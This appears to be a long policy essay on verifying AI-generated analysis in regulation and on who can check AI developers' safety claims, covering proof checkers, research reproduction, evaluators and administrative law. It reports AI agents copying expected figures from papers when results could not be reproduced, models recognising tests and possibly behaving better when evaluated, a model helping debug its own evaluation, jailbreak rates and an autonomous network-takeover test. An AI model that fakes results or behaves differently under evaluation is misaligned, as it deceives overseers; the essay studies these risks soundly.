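| Finding contradictions | Reading the two passages side by side | Contradictions the AI overlooked |
| Judging whether a study is trustworthy | Expert opinion, or events years later | The experts' opinion |

Even for the easier tasks, confirming an error that the AI reports is much simpler than confirming that there are none. If the AI reports that two tables disagree, a reviewer can check both in a minute, but if it reports no contradictions, the reviewer would have to repeat the whole search to be sure. Agencies can therefore rely on AI more safely to find faults in submissions than to confirm that a submission has none.

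### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The most reliable AI checks are in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. A proof covers every input of the kind it describes, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. A separate program, the proof checker, then examines each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that hallucination does little harm here because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is a small program that experts have verified, so a false proof is very unlikely to get past it.

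Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, that used Anthropic's Claude model to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The proofs apply to the compiled code, which is what a computer runs. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years, and it had to fix some of them before it could complete a proof. Earlier work of this kind was extremely slow. Experts needed 20 person-years, for example, to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

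*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs totaling 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. That is far more than anybody could review, but nobody has to review them because the proof checker does.

However, the proofs cover only part of what makes a library safe. A typical proof shows that test programs built from a library, running on one type of processor, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A library could meet that standard and still calculate the wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof applies only to its model of the program and its specification, the statement of what the program should do. As proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but the 737 MAX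 crashes support their point. A proof that MCAS followed its specification would not have prevented the crashes, because the design itself was unsafe.

Regulators could use such proofs for software that shuts down a reactor or controls a pacemaker. The applicant would submit the program, the specification and the proof, and the agency would run the checker itself. It would hardly matter which AI model had written the proof, and staff could spend their time checking whether the specification was right. The method would help much less with drug trials, because no proof can establish that a drug will work in patients.

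### Rerunning published research

The next best case is recomputation, where AI has improved quickly. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents the data and code behind 54 social science papers and asked them for 221 specific results. The agents had no web access, and the researchers had removed the papers' titles and authors from the files.

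| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Results reproduced correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every result correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Results for which the agent could not run the code | 0% | 17.8% |

Much of the gap came from practical problems such as missing software packages and file paths that worked only on the original researcher's computer. Claude Code fixed these every time. The best agent in 2024 solved only 19% of the hardest tasks on an older test of the same kind. Both companies have since released newer models, so these scores probably understate what is possible now.

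Ten of the 221 results could not be reproduced because the necessary data or code was missing. Both agents recognised this every time. Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test and included the published paper. Claude Code's overall score rose slightly, to 94.5%, but it recognised only 63.3% of the impossible cases, and Codex recognised 90%. When they missed an impossible case, the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. When the instructions also encouraged the agents to look for defensible methods that matched the published results, Claude Code recognised 70% of the impossible cases and Codex 60%.

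Ten cases is a small sample, even with three attempts at each, but the result matters to regulators because a submission always contains the answer the company wants. An agent that has read a claim that deaths fell by 20% may report 20% even when the data are incomplete. It may also try different ways of counting patients until one gives 20%.

The study leaves out the case that matters most to a regulator, in which the data contradict a published figure. People had already reproduced the other 211 results, so the test does not show how often an agent would notice such a contradiction. The agents also ran the original researchers' code, so they would have repeated any error in it. To find such an error in a company's code, an agent would have to write its own program from the trial plan.

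### Judging research proposals

Reviewers make many judgements that running a program cannot confirm, such as whether a trial compared its patients fairly or whether a list of possible reactor accidents leaves out a serious one. A recent test from AI safety research involved fairly similar judgements.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same research proposals as experienced safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher.

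With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. An agency should therefore not assume that a model that does well on such tests can also judge evidence. Baig and colleagues think future models could match researchers.

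TASTE also has limits as a measure of judgement. It measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. The researchers' estimated agreement with one another before discussion was only 53%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and had no web access. Both models and people might do better with the full data and more time.

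Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, so it was weak mainly on pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on those pairs, models focus too much on how well each proposal answers the question. A model that does this might give a high rating to a drug application that addresses every point in the FDA's guidance but depends on a badly run trial.

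Other studies also find that AI judges differ from experts. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), AI models ranked proposals on 20 research questions and agreed with a human panel's rankings less than individual reviewers did. Some models gave scores close to the panel's average but ranked the proposals differently. An agency that checked only an AI's average scores would miss this and might send the wrong applications for close review.

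AI does much better at designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best expert attempt with less than half as much computing for its experiments. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

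Feedback may explain why these results differ. In TasteVal, a model could run an experiment, see the result and try something else. In TASTE, a model had to choose between two proposals without learning how either would turn out. A reviewer judging a drug trial usually has to decide without that feedback too.

Reviewers can partly avoid this problem by asking AI for specific suspicions instead of a verdict. In the sotorasib case, an AI could have suggested comparing how many patients in each group never took their assigned drug. Checking the patient data would then have shown the large difference that FDA reviewers found. A person would still have to decide whether the difference made the trial unreliable, but could base that decision on the data rather than on the AI's opinion.

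### Argonne's projection

In May 2026, Dave presented a projection from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, that AI could cut nuclear review times by 65% and labour by up to 77%. The projection is more about questions and answers between the applicant and the regulator than about checking. Dave and colleagues propose that the applicant's and the NRC's AI agents exchange information directly, through a shared channel that records every message. A person would have to sign formal questions and other binding documents, but routine exchanges would need no approval.

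The model assumes a review with 4,000 formal questions that take an average of 89 hours each, counting work on both sides. At $250 an hour, this costs $89 million. The team then subtracts the share of labour that it expects AI to replace:

| Type of question | Share of questions | Hours each without AI | Labour AI replaces, low to high estimate | Saving, middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12% | 2 | 70–98% | $0.2 million |
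| Standard | 24% | 12 | 63–92% | $2.4 million |
| Complex | 57% | 120 | 53–80% | $48.8 million |
| Novel | 7% | 240 | 40–65% | $9.5 million |

The 77% is the average of the high estimates, weighted by hours. Dave and colleagues assumed these rates, drawing on studies of consultants and programmers and on forecasts by consulting firms. Nobody measured them in a regulatory review.

The team's demonstration does little to support the rates. The team ran a mock review of software that detects faults in a sodium purification system, and built the agents for both sides. In one exchange, the NRC's agent asked for some settings and test results, and the two agents settled the request in under two minutes. But routine questions like these account for only $0.2 million of the $61 million saving in the middle estimate. About 80% of the saving comes from complex questions, which need deep engineering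 analysis and coordination between several teams.

The exchange also shows the difference between getting an answer and verifying it. The applicant's agent reported the software's error rates and mentioned that a validation report was available, but the NRC's agent closed the question without asking for the report. The NRC's agent did better in a second exchange, where it asked twice for evidence that the software worked, learned that the formal test reports were unfinished, and drafted a formal question for a human reviewer to approve.

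The 65% reduction is from 42 months to 15, and 6 of those 15 months come before the application. The reduction depends heavily on how fast people review the AI's drafts. The model assumes staff can review 12.5 complex drafts and 3 novel ones a day. If they worked at half that speed, the same formulas would give about 20 months, which is longer than the 18 months in the president's order.

Neither the cost formula nor the time formula has a term for mistakes, so a wrong answer that everybody accepts adds no cost in the model and makes the review look faster. The model also treats the 4,000 questions as given, although knowing what to ask is one of the hardest parts of a review. The MAX case showed that a regulator can receive true answers to its questions and still miss the main danger.

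The comparison in Dave's talk is even less reliable. It sets $28 million and 15 months against the $500 million and seven years of the NuScale review. But the $500 million paid for about 2 million hours of work on NuScale's application, and the model covers only about 356,000 hours spent on questions. The $28 million is 94% less than the $500 million but 68% less than the paper's own baseline.

The proposal would usefully keep a permanent record, require a source for every technical claim, and reduce the time questions spend waiting between organisations. Cutting that delay need not weaken the review. But Dave and colleagues recognise that "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination", so a permanent record can still contain false claims.

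### When an AI check is independent

The evidence suggests four conditions that an AI check should meet to count as independent verification.

The AI should start from raw inputs, such as patient data or design records, not the applicant's summary. The best evidence for this comes from Alizadeh and colleagues, whose two agents both scored 100% on the older test when the files named the papers and authors. After the researchers removed those names, the scores fell to 88.9% and 76.5%. Regulators should also word their instructions neutrally, asking what the data show rather than whether they confirm a 20% reduction.

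The check should use a different model from the applicant's or, better, a different method, since even models from different companies make many of the same errors. A statistical program or a reactor simulation is less likely to miss the same problems as a language model, even if AI helps to set it up.

The AI should produce something that a person or a program can confirm, such as a page reference, a list of patients or code that staff can run, rather than a statement that the evidence is "adequate".

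Finally, the agency should know how often the check fails, which it can estimate by planting many errors in old submissions. If a tool catches all 100 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 planted errors, all of them caught. Even then, the result applies only to errors like the planted ones. NEI Magazine reports that the team behind Gordian, the tool that drafted 208 pages in a day, is developing a way to grade confidence in the tool's performance. A regulator would need its own tests, because the team has an interest in its tool being graded well.

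An agency meets none of these conditions if it asks the model that drafted a submission whether the text supports the claim of a 20% fall in deaths. It could instead give the patient data and trial plan to another model and have it write a program to count the deaths. A statistician could read the program and test it on data with known errors before using the result. That would meet all four conditions, but the agency would still have to visit hospitals to check whether the patient data were true.

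### Depending on the checker

One objection is that the agency would no longer have to trust the company's analysis but would instead have to trust an AI model that it did not build and cannot fully inspect. If AI recomputed every result for ten years, the agency might also have nobody left who could do the calculations by hand.

The usual reply is that regulators already rely on instruments they could not replace. No chemist can measure tiny amounts of a contaminant by eye, and nobody can do TRACE's calculations by hand. Laboratories manage this risk by testing their instruments on samples whose contents they know. An agency that regularly tests an AI checker this way would find out if it stopped working, so the agency can rely on the checker without being dependent on it in the sense that matters.

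This reply is convincing for proofs and largely convincing for recomputation, where the agency can prepare cases with known answers. It works poorly for judgements about whether evidence is trustworthy. TASTE had no better standard for correct answers than the opinions of researchers, who often disagreed, and an agency would have the same difficulty building a test.

Unlike a laboratory instrument's reading, a language model's answer can depend on how a company describes its evidence. A company with access to the agency's model, or a similar one, could revise its submission until the model no longer flagged problems. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests for years because the tests were predictable enough for the cars' software to recognise. Agencies should therefore keep some of their AI checks secret, vary them, and run them on data as well as text.

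The agency also needs people who can design the tests and recognise a wrong answer. This takes far fewer people than recomputing every submission by hand, which is an advantage of using AI. But the people designing the tests have to be able to do the analysis themselves, or they will not know which errors to plant.

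## Who can check the claims of AI developers?

AI developers also make safety claims, for example that a model refuses to help with hacking or cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon. Developers usually test these claims on their own computers, using other AI models for part of the work. Few laws require them to let anyone else repeat the tests.

### How developers produce their evidence

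OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors risky accounts, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A regulator can't work it out from the refusal rate alone, because that rate depends on which requests OpenAI chose and how it judged the answers.

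Many claims rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that produce a score. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored 100% on a hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, but 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. The two scores don't show whether the gap arose because the newer flaws are harder to exploit or because the older ones were in the model's training data.

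Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a benchmark score with a simple formula:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias, such as the effect of leaked questions, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, which is highest when its questions are about as hard as the best models can manage. If B halves, the random part of the score doubles. A fixed benchmark therefore becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose every leading model solves the same 90 of 100 tasks. Two models that score 94 and 97 then differ only on the other ten, where a few lucky answers could reverse their order.

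Replacing the easy tasks requires experts, who are scarce, and Esposito and Zhang argue that private firms will invest too little in this work because most of the benefit goes to the public. They recommend keeping the questions secret and publishing the procedures. But an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's online service sends the questions to the developer's computers. To keep the questions secret, the evaluator needs either a copy of the model or a firm agreement about the developer's logs.

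Tests with open-ended answers produce more text than people can read, so developers often have another AI model grade the answers. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, built AI judges for answers about the news. Experts wrote the standards and labelled examples, and the team adjusted each judge until its grades matched the experts' labels as closely as possible. On neutrality, the judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus, on a scale where 1 means it found every real case and raised no false alarms. On the quality of news sources, leading models without this preparation did much worse than the prepared judge. The team's company builds such judges, and experts may find news easier to grade than advice on weapons. Still, a regulator could ask any developer for the same measure of how well its grader agreed with experts on a particular test.

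A grader can report nearly the right number of failures and still misjudge many answers. Suppose that a model gives dangerous help in 200 of 10,000 answers, and the grader catches half of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers. It reports 198 failures, close to the true 200, but it has missed 100 dangerous answers and flagged 98 harmless ones. Somebody has to regrade a sample of the answers, including those that the grader passed, to discover this. A second model may not help much, because models often make the same errors.

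In an automated audit, AI also conducts the test. One model acts as the user, the model under test responds, and a third model scores the conversation. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool from 2025, works this way. It can cover far more situations than human testers, but it can easily miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for.

AI also helps build the tests and analyse the results. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated the same model, partly because of time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could influence its own evaluation this way. The disclosure was useful because outsiders could not have learned of the model's role from the results alone.

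At each step, the developer holds something that an outside checker would need:

| Step | What the developer holds | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model, its training data and the record of every attempt | New questions and enough computing power to run them |
| AI grading | The grader and its instructions | A random sample of answers and experts to regrade them |
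| Automated audit | The scenarios and full conversations | All the conversations, including those the report omits |
| Written report | The results that staff left out | The logs, and a chance to question the staff |

### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass a safety evaluation and still cause harm in use.

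Developers are better placed than outsiders to investigate whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers cannot run that experiment. Evaluators could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, but the developer holds the records of ordinary use. OpenAI lists monitoring of the model's actions and written reasoning among its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. An outside evaluator would need access to a sample of those records, with users' private details removed.

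### Three government evaluators

The UK, the United States and the European Union have each created a body that can test advanced models, but these bodies differ greatly in their resources and powers.

| Body | People and money | Access to models | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | By agreement, often before release | Founded without power to demand a model or stop a release |
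| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | By agreement | None to compel testing |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not testers | Can demand documents and access to a model | The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model |

The EU has the strongest formal powers. It can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, which could make up for a shortage of experts on its own staff. But the Commission has had enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use them. The UK institute has many specialists but no power to make a developer cooperate.

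### The UK institute's hardest test

In November 2026, the UK institute tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulation of a company's computer network. The institute had spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy contained no weak spot that the institute had planted for models to find.

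According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, each model started on a computer connected to the network, without any login details. It had to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. The institute gave the model that goal and no further help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run:

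| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

This is much stronger evidence than a developer's own score. The institute designed the network, chose the goal and ran the test. It needed no AI grader, because a model either recovers the password or does not, and a model cannot fake a success by recognising the test. A success therefore proves that the model has a dangerous ability. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that fails may still have the ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

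Twelve typical runs of the model cost only about $2,000, less than seven hours of an NRC reviewer's time at the full rate. The scarce resources were the experts who built the network and the access that OpenAI granted. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November with its cyber safeguards switched off. With the safeguards on, testers could have mistaken a refusal for a lack of skill, and only OpenAI could supply the model without them. OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November. The institute published its findings on 1 December, when the model was already on sale.

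The institute had also misconfigured the network's router, so the models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The institute says the models in effect started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

The error matters for the institute's claim that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both Astra models. Critical is OpenAI's highest rating for cyber abilities, and a model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can plan and carry out new attacks "end-to-end" on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The runs are good evidence that the models can get from a foothold to full control, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. However, real networks also have badly configured routers, and attackers exploit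 them. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which should settle the question.

Other features of the test made the attack easier. No security team was watching the network, and the institute had turned off one of Windows's protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network also had no cloud services, which most real companies use. The public knows about these limits and the router error because the institute published them. If a developer made a similar mistake in an internal test, outsiders would probably never learn of it.

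Irregular, a private evaluator, reached a different conclusion about one of the models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones. The evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", and the router error may explain part of the difference. A regulator who saw only one of the results could easily be too worried or too relaxed. To resolve the disagreement, each evaluator could run the model on the other's targets.

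Even if done perfectly, the institute's test would have checked only half of OpenAI's argument. OpenAI accepts that GPT-6.2 Astra is dangerous without safeguards but says its safeguards make the model safe enough to sell. The institute switched those safeguards off, so its test didn't measure how well they work. To judge that, the public still depends on figures such as the 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI says outsiders helped with its jailbreak testing.

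The test also lost much of its value the first time the institute ran it. Both Astra models succeeded on every attempt, so the institute can no longer use their success rates to tell which is more capable, though it can still use time and cost. The institute lost five months of work to this problem, which Esposito and Zhang describe.

### Should governments do the testing?

A government evaluator has no product to sell and can use knowledge that private firms lack, as the UK institute did when it consulted the National Cyber Security Centre. It can also build a permanent staff who learn from each model they evaluate. These are strong reasons to have one. The main objection is that it needs the goodwill of both developers and politicians.

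The US centre shows the second problem. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that created a process for developers to share models with the government voluntarily, according to Newsday. Officials finished the framework for reviewing these models by 1 August, but the White House would not tell Semafor whether it would publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. The good reasons for keeping the details of a hacking test secret don't apply to the criteria for a review or the list of companies that agreed to one.

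Officials at the U.S. centre for AI safety were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that PBS News carried in November (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. An evaluator that answers to the White House may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses a company the president supports, though the story does not show that anybody changed a finding.

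### Licensed private verifiers

Another proposal is to license private experts. A state would set the standards, decide which independent verification organisations meet them, and check that they still do. These organisations could pay specialists more than a government can, and several of them could cover far more AI products than one agency. They could also examine how a hospital or bank uses a model. This matters because the same model may be harmless for drafting emails but risky for choosing job applicants.

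Kalkar and colleagues describe the laws that US states passed in 2026:

- Connecticut started a pilot in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against standards that it sets.
- California created an official designation for verifiers, who must obtain it by 2028, but no developer has to use one.
- Illinois requires large developers of advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, covering catastrophic risks.

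Illinois went furthest, because developers there cannot refuse verification. Connecticut's pilot is still worthwhile, since it could show whether different verifiers reach the same conclusion about the same system. The state should have at least two verifiers assess some systems independently, as banking supervisors do when they have several banks assess the same hypothetical portfolio.

In Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would have the US centre license most of the verifiers. The FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months. Frequent assessments matter because a finding applies only to the version tested. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and they performed very differently on Zero Energy. A yearly audit could miss such a change.

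The most serious objection is that if a developer chooses and pays its verifier, a strict verifier may lose the contract to a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations themselves, want to separate the two roles through a fund that collects the money and pays the verifiers. That would remove the most direct pressure, though someone would still have to protect the fund from pressure by the companies that finance it.

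Licensing also requires agreement on what a competent test looks like, and many of the bills acknowledge that the standards do not exist yet. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. People also disagree about which evaluators to trust. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for developers or hold strong views about the risks, so a licence can require verifiers to disclose their history in the field but cannot require them to have none.

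In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. This could solve the access problem better than any law. But Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over publishing the findings, and the National Academies committee on Shuttle software had similar doubts about embedded checkers.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

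On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Among other things, they agreed to work with independent auditors. Officials and the companies later settled on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
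|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Speed is the best argument for this approach, because the auditors should start more than a year before the first compulsory audits in Illinois. Companies may also show a hired auditor, bound by a contract, material that they would never give a government or publish. Financial auditing works in much the same way and catches errors, although the law sets standards for financial auditors.

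The Accord has no such rules. Its commitments are voluntary, and it sets no deadline for auditors to finish. The order of its other deadlines is also odd, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors will apply. A company could in effect choose its auditor and then write the standards for the audit.

The audits are also limited by their purpose. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Such an audit would catch a model that deceives its developer or breaks into other companies' computers, but not a design that is itself unsafe, as MCAS was.

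Some auditors want stricter rules too. Desai's *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both commentators work for firms that would probably gain business from such rules, but their argument is sound, because a customer who wants only a certificate has no reason to pay for a thorough audit.

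### Evaluators without duties to be evaluated

The same imbalance appears outside the United States. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that are not home to a developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen of the twenty had rules or guidance in at least three of four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of their evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

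These governments are building the capacity to test models faster than they are creating duties for developers. There is a reasonable case for building capacity first. A government can fund an institute without passing a law, and a legal duty to undergo evaluation achieves little if nobody can carry out the evaluation. A country without a major developer has less leverage, since developers could withhold their models from its market. An institute with skilled staff can also help legislators write a duty that makes technical sense.

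Developers may withdraw access when it no longer suits them. The UK test went smoothly partly because the institute confirmed what OpenAI had already decided, that its model met the Critical threshold. Cooperation would be harder if, a few days before a planned launch, the institute found a dangerous ability that the developer denied. The institute could publish its finding, but the developer could launch anyway and decline to share its next model. In the EU, the Commission could demand the model and restrict its sale, if it had people able to repeat the test.

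## Does the law oblige an agency to check AI-generated analysis?

No general U.S. law requires an agency to verify an analysis before relying on it, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. But agencies must make reasonable decisions and explain them, and a court can set aside a decision that doesn't meet this standard. An agency that relies on a bad AI analysis may therefore lose in court. No court appears to have decided whether relying on an unchecked AI analysis is unlawful in itself.

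### What "arbitrary and capricious" means

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained the test in 1983, after the Transportation Department dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without considering whether to require airbags alone. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, quotes the Court's main points. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence or is too implausible to be a matter of expert opinion.

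Judges can examine an agency's reasoning closely, though they do not redo its analysis. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, reviewed the EPA's limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal power stations. The limits depended on scrubbers, which clean the exhaust, removing 92% of the gas over the long term. The two relevant scrubbers with data had removed only about 89%. One was a small pilot plant, and the other's figure covered just 15% of a six-month test. The EPA's lawyers argued that 92% was a reasonable figure between these results and the higher ones from other kinds of scrubber.

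The electricity companies replied that if one baseball player bats .400 and another .302, nobody should expect all future players to bat .350. The judges agreed that the EPA could not set the standard by taking a midpoint, but they upheld it because engineering reports explained how new scrubbers could reach 92%.

The case shows that courts can find a flaw in a technical argument, but the judges had help from an industry with the money and expertise to look for one. Claims that neither side disputes don't get this scrutiny.

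### Consultants and applicants

Courts let agencies use a great deal of outside help. Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of Am., AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980) reports that in 1980 the same court upheld most of a workplace limit on airborne lead, even though the agency had relied heavily on consultants who had earlier testified in favour of the limit. The court found this reliance questionable but not an improper private contact.

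Courts have been stricter when the analysis comes from the applicant. In 1972 another appeals court found that the Federal Power Commission had abdicated part of its responsibility by adopting an environmental statement from the power authority that wanted to build a transmission line. In 2023, Congress told agencies to let companies prepare their own environmental reviews, but required each agency to independently evaluate the review and take responsibility for its contents. This explicit duty to check applies equally if AI wrote the review. But it covers only environmental reviews, and the law leaves open whether the agency has to redo any calculations.

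### Can a language model meet the rules for computer models?

In *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the EPA used a computer model to forecast how its standard would affect the power industry. The judges accepted this on the understanding that the agency would disclose the model's data and assumptions, consider public comments, and admit uncertainty, and that responsibility for the decision would stay "with the agency rather than the computer". Later courts added that an agency must fully defend a model if someone challenges it.

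A language model fits these conditions less well:

| What courts expect | Conventional computer model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The agency can publish the equations and inputs | The agency can publish the prompts and source documents, but the supplier usually keeps the training data secret |
| Admission of uncertainty | Staff can vary the inputs and report the range of results | Staff can run the same prompt many times, but consistent answers may still be wrong |
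| Responsibility | An official can explain why the forecast is credible | An official may have only edited the text |

A language model's answers can vary between runs, and how much this matters in court probably depends on what the agency used the model for. If the model drafted an argument, opponents can test the argument as they would one written by a civil servant, whose first draft nobody could reproduce either. If the model's output is part of the evidence, as when it ranks studies or counts objections, the agency has to defend how the model produced it, and a result that changes from run to run is much harder to defend.

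Agencies are most likely to run into legal trouble when they use AI to analyze public comments, because they must respond to the significant comments on a proposed rule. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes the Transportation Department using AI to sort comments and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention using it to judge whether each commenter supports a rule. Former officials warned that courts might overturn decisions made with the help of AI.

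Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments and its AI tool overlooks one that identifies a serious danger. If staff reread a random sample of 500, they have a 5% chance of finding it. Sampling would show how often the tool is wrong, but an agency can lose a case over one missed comment. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, recommends avoiding AI where checking the output would take as much work as doing the analysis, and is unsure whether checking would take less work when the task is reading comments.

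### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's main reason was speed. A complex rule can take years, and a safety rule protects nobody while it is delayed. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted a complete draft ready for White House review within 30 days and said staff should need no more than 20 minutes to get a draft from Gemini.

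At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Staff recalled that the sample document lacked the text of the regulation, and that the presenter called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". Agencies explain their rules in the preamble, so judges look there for the reasons.

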